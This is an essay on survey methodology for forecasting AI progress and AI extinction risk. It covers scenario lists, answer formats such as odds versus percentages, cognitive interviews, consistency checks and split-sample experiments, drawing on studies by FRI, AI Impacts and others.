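In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often various problems stop a car from starting. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", to which they gave 7.8% on average. Another group saw the same list without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had given those three causes 39% in total, so the second group should have given "all other problems" about 47%. They gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics made the same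 kind of mistake.

Part of the reason is that people forget causes they can't see, but Fox and Clemen showed that this can't be the whole explanation. Even experts in decision analysis tended towards equal shares, though the tendency was weaker when people knew more about the subject.

With three scenarios, an equal share is 33.3%. Suppose an economist believes rapid progress has a 10% chance, but her answer moves a third of the way toward an equal share. She will write 2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 33.3%, or 17.8%. With six scenarios, an equal share would be 16.7%, and she would write 12.2%.

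The effect is most worrying when researchers add scenarios together. Karger and colleagues' first listed finding is that a majority of respondents expected significant progress by 2030. They base this on the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios, which averaged 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public. But someone who knew nothing and divided 100% equally among the three scenarios would give those two 67%. Adding a fourth scenario, in which AI stalls, would reduce that person's total to 50% without any change in what they expect.

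Respondents clearly weren't just giving each scenario a third, since economists gave 39% to slow, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The public's answers were more even, at 41%, 41% and 18%. Fox and Clemen would predict this for people who know less about AI, though it may also be what the public believes. Either way, the finding that a majority expects significant progress needs checking with a different list of scenarios.

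Adding a "none of these" option would help less than Bouchard's critics and supporters might expect. The car experiment suggests that people assign too little probability to a vague catch-all option, so a survey should describe the scenario in which AI progress stalls in as much detail as the others.

### Using scenarios as conditions

Scenarios work better when respondents assume each one in turn and say what would follow. An economist can forecast growth under rapid progress without saying how likely rapid progress is, so the tendency to give every scenario an equal probability can't distort the forecast.

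Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of this kind from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast economic measures for 2030 and 2050 with nothing supposed, then again under each scenario. These are the economists' median forecasts for 2030:

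| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Nothing supposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Economists expect noticeably faster growth if AI becomes very capable, but they consider such AI unlikely. The last column alone would make it seem that they expect little from AI. They don't expect explosive growth even under rapid progress, where their median growth forecast for 2050 is 3.5%, compared with 5.3% among AI experts.

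Having both kinds of forecast also allows a check. Weighting the three growth forecasts by the economists' average scenario probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%, almost exactly the 2.5% they forecast with nothing supposed. (This is rough, since it mixes medians with averages.)

The researchers similarly checked whether each respondent's overall forecast lay between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. They asked experts who failed this test to reconsider, and discarded the answers that still failed. The growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who had no chance to revise. These revisions and exclusions had little effect on the medians. For example, the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress had been 3.5% beforehand.

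However, the test is reliable only if the three scenarios cover every possible future. Someone who expects AI to stall might forecast 1.8% growth overall and 2.0% if the slow scenario comes true. Her forecasts are consistent if she takes the slow scenario literally, but the researchers would have discarded her answers. Some of the discarded answers may therefore have come from the people Bouchard thought the list had left out.

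Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. When the researchers broke down the total variation in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16% of it, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

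One reason to be careful about offering several scenarios is that each combines progress in research, creative work and robotics, so two economists who suppose "rapid progress" may picture different AI capabilities. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would then look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was limited, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same direction, towards better software and slower progress in robotics.

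The other is that the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement about which is more likely. This probably doesn't overturn the result. Suppose half the economists were certain of slow progress and half of moderate progress, with growth forecasts of 2.0% and 2.6%. The difference would add 0.3² = 0.09 to a total variance of about 2.2, or 4%, still far below 16%.

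Comparing forecasts across scenarios also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Economists' median forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 is 59.2% under slow AI progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. The researchers attribute the difference, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, but add that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, which respondents have to imagine for themselves.

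### Building a set of scenarios

The first step is to choose one capability to vary across the scenarios. The FRI scenarios vary five: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. With three levels of each, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and the list describes only three of them. Murphy was right that a complete set would be far too long, but a writer can avoid needing one by asking about software and robots in separate questions.

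The writer then divides the range into options with no gaps or overlaps, and leaves the highest one open-ended. The lowest option should describe no progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a good example, the OECD scenario "Progress stalls". In it, AI in 2030 can still quickly do tasks that take people hours, but it makes unreliable claims and needs detailed instructions and checking, much as before. The OECD considered this plausible, along with three scenarios with faster progress.

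A question about software might read:

"At the end of 2030, how long a programming job will an AI system be able to complete at least half the time, for no more than a programmer's pay?"

- No longer than today (the survey states the current length)
- Longer than today, up to 4 times as long
- More than 4 times and up to 16 times as long
- More than 16 times as long

The options have no labels such as "slow", because people disagree about whether a fourfold increase is slow. Stating the current length also gives respondents the same starting point. Respondents give a probability for each of the four options, and the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

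To measure how strongly respondents are drawn towards giving every option an equal share, the survey writer can show a random half of them a version that splits the last option, above 16 times, into two at 64 times. Equal shares would put 25% above 16 times in the original version and 40% in the split version. If the average answer for that range is 21.7% in the original version and 26.7% in the split version, respondents are moving about a third of the way from their underlying belief towards equal shares (5 / 15), and that belief is about 20%.

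Scenarios that serve as conditions may need a few more details, but only ones that affect the consequence respondents are asked to predict. For example, to forecast unemployment among drivers, respondents need to know what robots and self-driving cars can do, but not whether AI writes good novels.

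## Choosing the form of the answer

Respondents who have understood the scenario and accepted the supposition still have to answer with a percentage, odds, a date, a word or a ticked box. The form they are given can change their answer more than anything else in the question, although it shouldn't matter, since 2% and "1 in 50" are the same probability.

### The same event in percentages and in odds

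As part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, who estimated the chances of extinction as percentages. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

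| Median answer from the public | As a percentage | As 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The often-quoted ratio of 750,000 is therefore for extinction from any cause, and the ratio for AI is slightly smaller. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. FRI had set out to study the disagreement between the tournament's experts and superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.38%, only a factor of eight apart.

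Respondents still gave AI a similar share of the danger in both formats. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when they answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. Comparisons between risks may remain useful even when a change of format makes the absolute figures useless.

FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and being asked again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) separates the effects of format and examples in three experiments on ordinary hazards. People gave very different estimates in the forms "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and seeing comparison risks did not shrink that difference. The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events but changed estimates for more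 common hazards less. Both of FRI's changes could therefore have affected the answers, and the examples would not have cancelled the effect of the format.

Asking for odds probably lowers answers because odds sound larger than the equivalent percentages. Pighin et al. (2023) describe an experiment in which more people wanted a lottery ticket when its chance of winning appeared as "1 in 27" than as "3.7%". If 1 in 50 sounds like a serious danger and 2% sounds like a small one, a respondent who wants to express "very unlikely" has to give a smaller probability when answering in odds. But the effect is modest and concerns how people perceive a number they are given, so it can hardly explain a factor of 600,000 alone.

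The examples gave respondents very small numbers to copy. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (80,000 Hours podcast, September 2024), Karger describes a follow-up in which FRI removed the rarest examples. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. He thinks they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have meant that they considered the risk very low. In either case, "1 in 30 million" was not the kind of estimate a cost-benefit analysis needs.

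A proper test would randomly assign new respondents to four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. The group with percentages and examples would read that lightning kills 0.0003% of people. A fifth group could see odds only for common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), to check whether any list of odds lowers the answers or only a list of rare events does. A few dozen people per group would be enough to detect differences as large as FRI's. Nobody seems to have published a replication between 2024 and October 2026, and Karger said in the interview that FRI had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or experts.

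### Does a researcher's 5% mean something much smaller?

If members of the public write 5% when they would accept 1 in 15 million, the AI researchers whose median answer in ESPAI was 5% might do the same. AI Impacts doubts this for four reasons.

It argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. This is the weakest reason, because the median member of FRI's public sample wrote 2% for AI, rather than 0% or 1%, and then a number in the millionths. People rarely see percentages below 1% or above 99%, so they may use a number well inside that range to mean "very unlikely". Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She said she had to be an optimist when asked about human extinction from AI, and put the chance at about 15%.

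AI Impacts also points to the rest of the distribution. Many researchers wrote 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of those answers stood for tiny numbers too, or if the true distribution had many values above 10% and few around 5%. The second possibility is less odd than it sounds, since a field could contain one group that takes the risk seriously and another that dismisses it. But if only the answers below 10% to the general extinction question in 2023 really meant one in a million, the mean would fall from 16.2% but stay above 10%, while the median would fall from 5% to one in a million. In every version of the question at least 41.2% of respondents wrote 10% or more, so the others made up at most 58.8% and contributed less than 5.9 points to the mean.

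The third reason is that FRI's effect is extreme and, to AI Impacts' knowledge, has appeared only once. That is a good reason to distrust its size, but its direction is less doubtful because the experiments on ordinary hazards also found that format strongly affects estimates. AI Impacts adds that even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more reliable, and nothing in FRI's experiment suggests that they are.

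Lastly, researchers who had given AI "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar or slightly higher estimates, even though thinking more about it should bring other rare events to mind and lower their estimates. This is decent evidence, but people who are already worried are more likely to think about AI, and those who follow the debate usually see its estimates given as percentages.

Together, these reasons make it unlikely that ESPAI's results would fall by anything like a factor of 600,000, but they don't rule out a tenfold fall in the median. Asking a random half of the respondents in one round to answer in odds would show how large the fall is, without adding any questions.

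The public's percentages also vary between surveys. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was around 15%, compared with FRI's 2%. Even if everyone who answered 1% had meant one in a million, the median would have been the same.

### Answers of 0% and 50%

Surveys that let respondents give any number as a probability often get a surplus of answers at exactly 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied why in 1999 and concluded that many of these respondents aren't estimating a probability. They are writing down the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech can mean "I have no idea".

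Answers of 50% that mean "don't know" do little harm when the true average is near 50%, but they badly inflate the mean for a rare event. If 8% of the people who answered ESPAI's general question had written 50% because they didn't know, they would account for 4 of the 16.2 points, and without them the mean would be 12.2 / 0.92, or 13.3%. The mean is safe when people write small percentages for tiny ones, but vulnerable when they write large ones for "don't know". The median is vulnerable to the first error and safe from the second.

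The simplest way to tell the two kinds of 50% apart is to ask respondents which they mean. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has followed up answers of 50% by asking whether the respondent thinks both outcomes are about equally likely or is just unsure about the chances. A survey can also use questions whose answers ought to differ. Someone who gives 50% for a catastrophe by 2040 and 50% for one by 2100 either is certain that the danger will be over by 2040 or, much more likely, has no number in mind.

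A follow-up question can also show whether an answer of 0% is a refusal to suppose the assumption. Some respondents who write zero have only rounded down a very small chance, so the follow-up needs the option "It could happen, but the chance is below 1%." Respondents who choose it can then give odds. Zeros barely affect an ordinary mean, but a single zero makes the geometric mean (the nth root of n answers multiplied together) zero, and some forecasters use the geometric mean for small probabilities.

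Probabilities from surveys can still be informative. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note that the average survival probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study are very close to those in life tables, and vary with smoking and illness as actual death rates would suggest. But people know a good deal about their own health and have watched relatives grow old. They probably answer 50% to mean "I don't know" more often when the question is about a machine that nobody has built. It is best to keep the 50% answers in the data and publish the results with and without them, since dropping them may exclude people who admit to being unsure.

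### Asking how strong the evidence is

A respondent who writes 50% because she has no idea needs a way to report her ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the usual question about probability and adding two more, one on how strong the evidence is that the outcome will occur and one on how strong the evidence is that it will not. If the two added answers sum to less than 100%, the remainder is ignorance.

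If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one of the six sides has a star. Your support for "a star will come up" is therefore 1/6, which Lohn calls "Belief". The two blank sides make the evidence against it 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. "Plausibility" is everything the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might go by the three sides you have seen and answer 1/3.

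Lohn applies this to a group of worried experts who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. Two of them could mean quite different things by that number:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

An ordinary survey would record two respondents as 25% even if they gave that answer for very different reasons. One thinks she has all the information she needs and that the evidence is mostly reassuring. The other thinks hardly anyone knows anything. A government that believed the second respondent should pay for research before anything else, because new evidence could move her estimate a long way in either direction.

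Lohn's formula is less convincing than the idea behind it because it leaves out ignorance. It calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. An expert who reports 25% for, none against and 75% ignorance would then have a probability of 100%, though she has claimed only weak evidence on one side. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead would change the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%. The formula is therefore unsuitable for turning these answers back into probabilities to compare with ESPAI's.

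Combining several experts' answers is harder still. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, it is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Two survey teams could therefore publish figures ten times apart from identical interviews. Lohn calls this variety of methods and results an important shortcoming.

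Lohn had not seen these measures used for AI risk, so there are also no earlier results to compare with. Respondents may read "How certain are you that this will occur?" as the probability question again, so Lohn's alternative wording, which asks about the strength of the evidence, is safer. The two questions are worth adding to a survey of a small panel of experts who can explain their answers. In a repeated survey, they should come after the probability question, whose wording and position should stay the same so that its results remain comparable with earlier rounds.

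### Asking for a probability or for a date

Questions about when something will happen can take two forms. A fixed-year question gives the date and asks for the probability ("How likely is HLMI by 2040?"). A fixed-probability question gives the probability and asks for the date ("By which year is HLMI 50% likely?"). Both answers are points on the same curve, which shows how the probability of HLMI rises over time. A respondent who thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2045 should answer "50%" if the question gives 2045 and "2045" if it gives 50%.

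ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent one of the two forms. According to AI Impacts, respondents keep the same form throughout to reduce confusion. In the 2023 round, the fixed-year answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057 (34 years away), and the fixed-probability answers implied a 50% chance by 2040 (17 years away).

One likely reason is that people make different errors with each form. People who are unsure about a named year may give a fairly low percentage out of caution, which pushes the 50% date later. People asked for the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% may think of one plausible date and spread the other two around it. Asking for years also implies that the chance eventually reaches 90%. Sceptics can answer "never", but with a fixed year they only have to give a low percentage.

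Experiments on other topics slightly favour naming the values and asking respondents for the probabilities. In 2008 Ali Abbas, David Budescu and colleagues found that participants were a little more accurate and contradicted themselves less with this method than when they were given probabilities and asked for values. In 2004 Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that people are much less overconfident when they judge how likely a given range is to contain the answer than when they produce a range themselves.

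This is weak support for ESPAI's later date. None of those participants was forecasting an unprecedented technology, and the years listed in a question can suggest to respondents when to expect it. ESPAI's own history favors the form that gives earlier dates, since its combined forecast has moved from 2061 to 2042 since 2016 and earlier dates would have needed less correction. A better test would score forecasts from both forms on ESPAI's narrower milestones as AI reaches them.

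ESPAI's researchers fit a curve to each respondent's answers and average the curves, which is how the 2023 round arrived at 2047. Suppose the fixed-year curve is at 28% and the fixed-probability curve at 50% after 17 years, for an average of 39%. If they are at 50% and 68% after 34 years, the average is 59%, so it passes 50% between 17 and 34 years ahead. Averaging is sensible if the two forms err in opposite directions, but if one is right, the average keeps about half of the other's error. It also hides a 17-year disagreement that comes from the form of the question, so the two dates belong next to any published average.

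A survey that can use only one form should usually name the years. The answers are then directly useful to anyone planning for a particular date, and respondents who think the technology will never arrive can say so. The list of years should end with "at any time", because otherwise researchers won't learn what respondents expect after the last year.

### Numbers, ranges and words

Open-ended percentage answers are easy to average and suit events with a chance of at least a few per cent. Chances below 1% need decimals, which people seldom write. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts such as "5 in 10,000" may work better for such small chances. It warns against making people compare odds with different denominators, because some assume that a larger denominator means a larger risk and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent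 who makes that mistake when filling in "1 in X" will enter a larger X to report a larger risk.

Asking respondents to "imagine 100 futures" helps them keep to a condition, but a count out of 100 can't express a probability between 0 and 1%. Even specialists may be unable to picture the cases. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking Dutch doctors to imagine 100 patients with cancer of the oesophagus and certain other characteristics. The doctors found this demanding, if not impossible, because the disease is so rare in the Netherlands. They also disliked marking a bare line from 0 to 1, and when they put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them to look nice. The researchers ended up with a scale labelled with both numbers and words.

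Ranges are quick to answer, but respondents infer from them what is normal, and wide ranges hide changes that fall within them. For very small risks, a contributor to the forum discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then for a number within it. This spares respondents the decimals and doesn't require them to know the odds of being struck by lightning. But the middle of a list that runs down to 1 in 10 billion is 1 in 100,000, and people who have no idea will tend to choose answers near it. Random halves of the sample should therefore see lists of different lengths.

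Verbal answers are the easiest to give but the hardest to use afterwards, because people interpret expressions such as "very likely" differently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested ways of attaching numbers to these expressions on 924 participants. Printing the range in brackets right after the word helped most, so a verbal scale should offer "unlikely (5–20%)" rather than put the numbers in a separate table.

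| Use of the answer | Form |
|---|---|
| Average forecast of an event that is fairly likely | Free percentage, with follow-ups to 0% and 50% |
| Cost-benefit analysis of a rare catastrophe | Order of magnitude, then odds, with percentages for a random half |
| Planning for a particular date | Probability by fixed years |
| Change since an earlier survey | The earlier form, even if it has faults |
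| Rough picture of public opinion | Words with ranges in brackets |

Whichever form an online survey uses, it can restate each answer in a different form before the respondent moves on: "You wrote 2%. That is 1 chance in 50. Is that what you meant?" A respondent who wrote "1 in 30 million" would see that she had rated extinction as less likely than a random newborn becoming president. The survey should record both the original and the revised answer, because the restatement may sway respondents as much as it helps them.

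Researchers can test which forms help by using them on rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison made her estimate more accurate, but nobody can tell whether the comparisons in FRI's survey, which lowered the answers, did the same. Karger also mentioned a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some forms were producing more accurate forecasts than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point. Even a form that works for bee stings may fail for an event that has never happened, because there are no past cases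 to count.

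## Testing whether respondents answered the intended question

Survey writers can check whether respondents understood a question about AI risk, even though nobody can yet check the resulting estimates against events. Few writers seem to do so. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that surveyed people about AI, and 38 of them reported no testing of their materials before data collection.

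Suppose a first draft reads "How likely is it that superintelligence will destroy humanity?" Respondents can't tell whether to assume that superintelligence will exist, and the question doesn't define "superintelligence" or "destroy humanity" or give a date.

### The rewritten question

The earlier advice on assumptions, definitions and outcomes leads to a block like this:

**Definition.** "An independent panel picks 100 research projects in science, engineering and medicine. An AI system does every project without human help, and leading human teams do the same projects without AI. Both have the same time and budget. The system passes the test if judges who don't know who did the work prefer its results in at least 90 projects."

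1. "What is the probability that an AI system passes this test by the end of 2050?"
2. "Suppose that an AI system does pass this test by the end of 2050, even if you think that unlikely. What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI has caused the number of living people to fall below 5,000?"
3. "Suppose instead that no AI system passes this test by the end of 2050. What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI has caused the number of living people to fall below 5,000?"
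4. "What was the main reason for your answer about the case where an AI system passes the test?" (a box for one or two sentences)

A note under questions 2 and 3 tells respondents to count AI as the cause if the fall would probably not have happened by then without it. A random half of respondents see question 3 before question 2. The questions no longer use the word "superintelligence", because respondents who know it from films or headlines may rely on those instead of the definition. The outcome is narrower than "destroy humanity", so researchers who also want to measure beliefs about permanent rule by AI need another question.

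Much later in the survey, question 5 asks for the unconditional probability: "What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI has caused the number of living people to fall below 5,000?"

### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, a tester thinks aloud while answering the draft survey in front of a researcher. AI Impacts tests ESPAI's questions this way. In *Things I believe about making surveys, after making some surveys*, Katja Grace says that any given reader is very likely to misunderstand a question, even when it seems clear to its writer. She recommends sitting down with one person after another until some of them are not confused at all.

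The interviewer can start with an easy practice question, such as how many windows the tester's home has, to get her used to thinking aloud. QRCA Views' *Cognitive Interviewing 101* (2026) suggests asking testers to "tell me everything you are thinking about as you decide on your answer". The interviewer listens, notes the numbers and asks follow-up questions, or probes. Probing after each question captures the tester's thoughts while they are fresh, but a probe about question 2 can affect how she reads question 3. Because she gives only three numbers, it is better to wait until she has given them all.

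These probes suit question 2:

| Probe | A reply that reveals a problem |
|---|---|
| "What did you suppose had happened?" | "That an AI had escaped from the lab." |
| "When did the AI you pictured pass the test?" | "Around 2080, I'd say." |
| "What would have to happen for the outcome to come true?" | "Most people would lose their jobs." |
| "How did you arrive at that number?" | "I've read that experts say 5%." |
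| "Did you allow for the chance that it never happens?" | "Of course, that's why I went so low." |

The last probe is saved for the end because it hints at a mistake, which some testers will then claim to have avoided. Suppose a tester called Iris writes 60% for question 1 and 6% for question 2. When asked how she got 6%, she says she put the danger at about one in ten and took 60% of that, so she has given the joint probability instead of the conditional one. A possible fix is to begin question 2 with "Imagine 100 futures in which an AI system passes this test by the end of 2050" and ask in how many of them the outcome happens.

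Testers are better at finding problems than at suggesting fixes. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* describes about ten such sessions before the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. The testers reliably found weak spots, but several times the team made a change that one tester had suggested and the next tester suggested reversing it. They disagreed, for example, about whether the risk scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Cognitive Interviewing* warns that a new wording can bring new problems, so changes may need another round of testing.

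Ten interviews per round is a reasonable number. If one respondent in five would misread a question in a certain way, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten interviewees will do so (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 67% for five interviewees. If only one respondent in twenty would misread it that way, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will. Ten interviews are also too few to show how common a misreading is.

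The best testers are people who could have taken the survey itself, but using them leaves fewer respondents, which is a problem when only a hundred experts are suitable. AI Impacts tested new questions on both students and AI researchers. A small survey could use students in the first round and save the experts for the last round. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* suggests that if the group of experts is very small, it may be quicker to interview most of them instead of using a questionnaire.

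Even after the ten sessions, the scenarios in that survey overlapped, and the team suspected that respondents had interpreted them differently without saying so. The account calls such failures "silent" because researchers may average the answers without noticing that people answered different questions.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some silent failures can be detected by checking whether a respondent's answers are consistent. Suppose Karim answers 60%, 10% and 1% to the first three questions. His answers imply an unconditional probability of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. If he writes 7% for question 5, he has probably rounded, but rounding would not explain 20%. His overall estimate should lie between 1% and 10%, however likely he thinks it is that an AI system passes the test.

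Different misreadings produce different mismatches. All four respondents in this table hold the same beliefs as Karim's first three answers, and all give 60% to question 1 and 1% to question 3:

| What the respondent did | Question 2 | Question 5 | Implied by questions 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered as intended | 10% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Gave the joint probability in question 2 | 6% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
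| Reversed question 2, giving the chance of such AI if the outcome happens | 94% | 6.4% | 57% |
| Took such AI for granted in question 5 | 10% | 10% | 6.4% |

Karim's 20% fits none of these rows. He may have had a wider outcome in mind when he answered question 5, such as the collapse of civilisation, or he may have no settled view. To find out, researchers can ask him the same questions a week later. If he again answers about 10% to question 2 and 20% to question 5, his beliefs are fairly stable and he understands the outcome differently in the two questions. If his answers to the same question differ just as much from one week to the next, his belief is unstable.

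Many surveys can't contact people twice, but researchers can also check the direction of the mismatches across the whole sample. A common misreading makes most of them go the same way, while unstable beliefs produce mismatches in both directions. Researchers should count how many people answered above and below their implied figure instead of averaging the differences, because someone whose answers imply 6% has much more room to err upwards than downwards. The survey can also ask people like Karim at the end, "Your earlier answers imply about 6%, but you wrote 20%. Which is closer to your view, and why?"

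ESPAI's questions about dates allow a similar check, since an event can't be less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. According to Grace and colleagues, 196 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 broke this rule at least once, for example by giving a lower probability for 20 years than for 10. In at least one question, seven of them also gave percentages for the three dates that added up to 100%, and may have thought they were supposed to divide 100% among the dates. The survey team removed both kinds of answer, but it looked for totals of 100% only among people who had already broken the rule. Someone who divided 100% into 20%, 30% and 50% would have passed the first check, because those numbers could also be a sensible forecast.

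Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Respondents who remember their first three answers can calculate 6.4% and write it down to look consistent, even if they would otherwise have answered differently. Putting other questions in between makes this harder, but the best protection is to ask a random half of respondents question 5 before the block. Suppose respondents who see the block first average 8% on question 5, matching the average implied by their earlier answers, but those who see question 5 first average 14%. The block has then changed people's answers, and the match is little evidence of how people understand question 5 alone.

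The changed answers may still be better ones. Grace thinks a sequence of questions can help people think something through in a way they would endorse, and distinguishes this from choosing questions to get a convenient result. Some respondents may have lowered their estimates because the block reminded them that the AI might not arrive, and others to avoid an apparent contradiction. Researchers could tell these apart only by knowing respondents' reasons.

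A respondent can also misinterpret several questions in the same way without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks AI "causes" every death in a war fought with AI weapons will make that mistake in questions 2, 3 and 5, so their answers will still be numerically consistent.

### Split-sample experiments

Iris's mistake left two candidate wordings for question 2, the original and the one that begins "Imagine 100 futures". To find out whether they get different answers, researchers show each one to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. The number of people needed for each version is

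n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the wordings really get the same average answer, the experiment will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

For a difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 25 points, which is typical of ESPAI's extinction questions, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25 = 392 people per version. At the 10% response rate of ESPAI's 2024 round, getting 784 answers for two versions would take about 7,840 invitations. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so a small survey should test only the one or two changes that matter most.

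Researchers can't measure how much a question's wording affects the answers by testing only one wording. If the average answer is 12%, respondents may really believe 12%, or they may believe 6% and the wording may have doubled it. Adding respondents makes the 12% more precise but doesn't show how much of it comes from the wording. Even an experiment with two wordings can't show which is better, but the interviews can help. If eight of ten testers explain the "100 futures" version correctly and only five explain the original correctly, that is a modest reason to prefer the new one.

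Sometimes the difference is negligible. ESPAI's 2023 round asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave examples of such research. One version added the example of reducing bias in AI models so that decisions would be fair. Some respondents might support fairness research more readily than work on existential risk, but Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions among 1,329 people (p = 0.56) and combined the results. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, so the extra example can't have mattered much. The same finding with 50 people per version would have been very weak evidence, because an experiment that small would miss even a 10-point difference about half the time if the standard deviation were 25.

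### Unusual patterns and the reasons behind them

Some misunderstandings show up in the results as an unusually large number of identical answers. For example, misunderstanding may explain the surplus of 0% and 100% answers when ESPAI asked how much AI progress would have been lost if an input, such as funding or the fall in computing costs, had been halved.

Some respondents may have answered the reverse question and given the share of progress that would have remained. Someone who thought the halving would have made no difference would then have written 100%, and someone who thought it would have stopped all progress would have written 0%. The question about computing was harder still, because it described costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had actually fallen by a factor of 100, respondents had to imagine it falling by a factor of 10, not 50. But the extreme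 answers appeared for every input, so the logarithmic scale can't be their main cause. Some respondents may also have meant the extreme answers they gave.

A box asking respondents for their reasons would help tell these people apart. "Companies would have found the money elsewhere" is a reason to answer 0%, while "I thought 100% meant we would still have everything" is a misreading. In the block about superhuman research AI, question 4 helps distinguish reasons from misreadings in the answers to question 2, and also shows who rejected the premise.

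A survey researcher who commented on *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* warned that open questions take much more time and effort, and that bored or annoyed people answer the rest of the survey less carefully or leave. Those who leave may also differ from those who stay. It is therefore better to show question 4, which asks for a reason, to only a random quarter of respondents. If 100 people give a reason and 10 reject the premise, the rate in the whole sample is about 10%, give or take 6 points. Two people should classify the reasons separately, without seeing the numbers, and compare their results.

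When a reason is too short to classify, a chatbot can ask for more detail. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes a web experiment in which a chatbot probed the open answers of 1,800 participants. Respondents may also use AI to answer. Tahaei and colleagues ran a trial survey with 300 people and threw out 12 responses that appeared to come from an AI system or the internet.

A comprehension question is quicker to analyse:

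"When you answered question 2, what were you supposed to assume?"

- That an AI system passes the test by the end of 2050
- That an AI system passes the test and becomes dangerous
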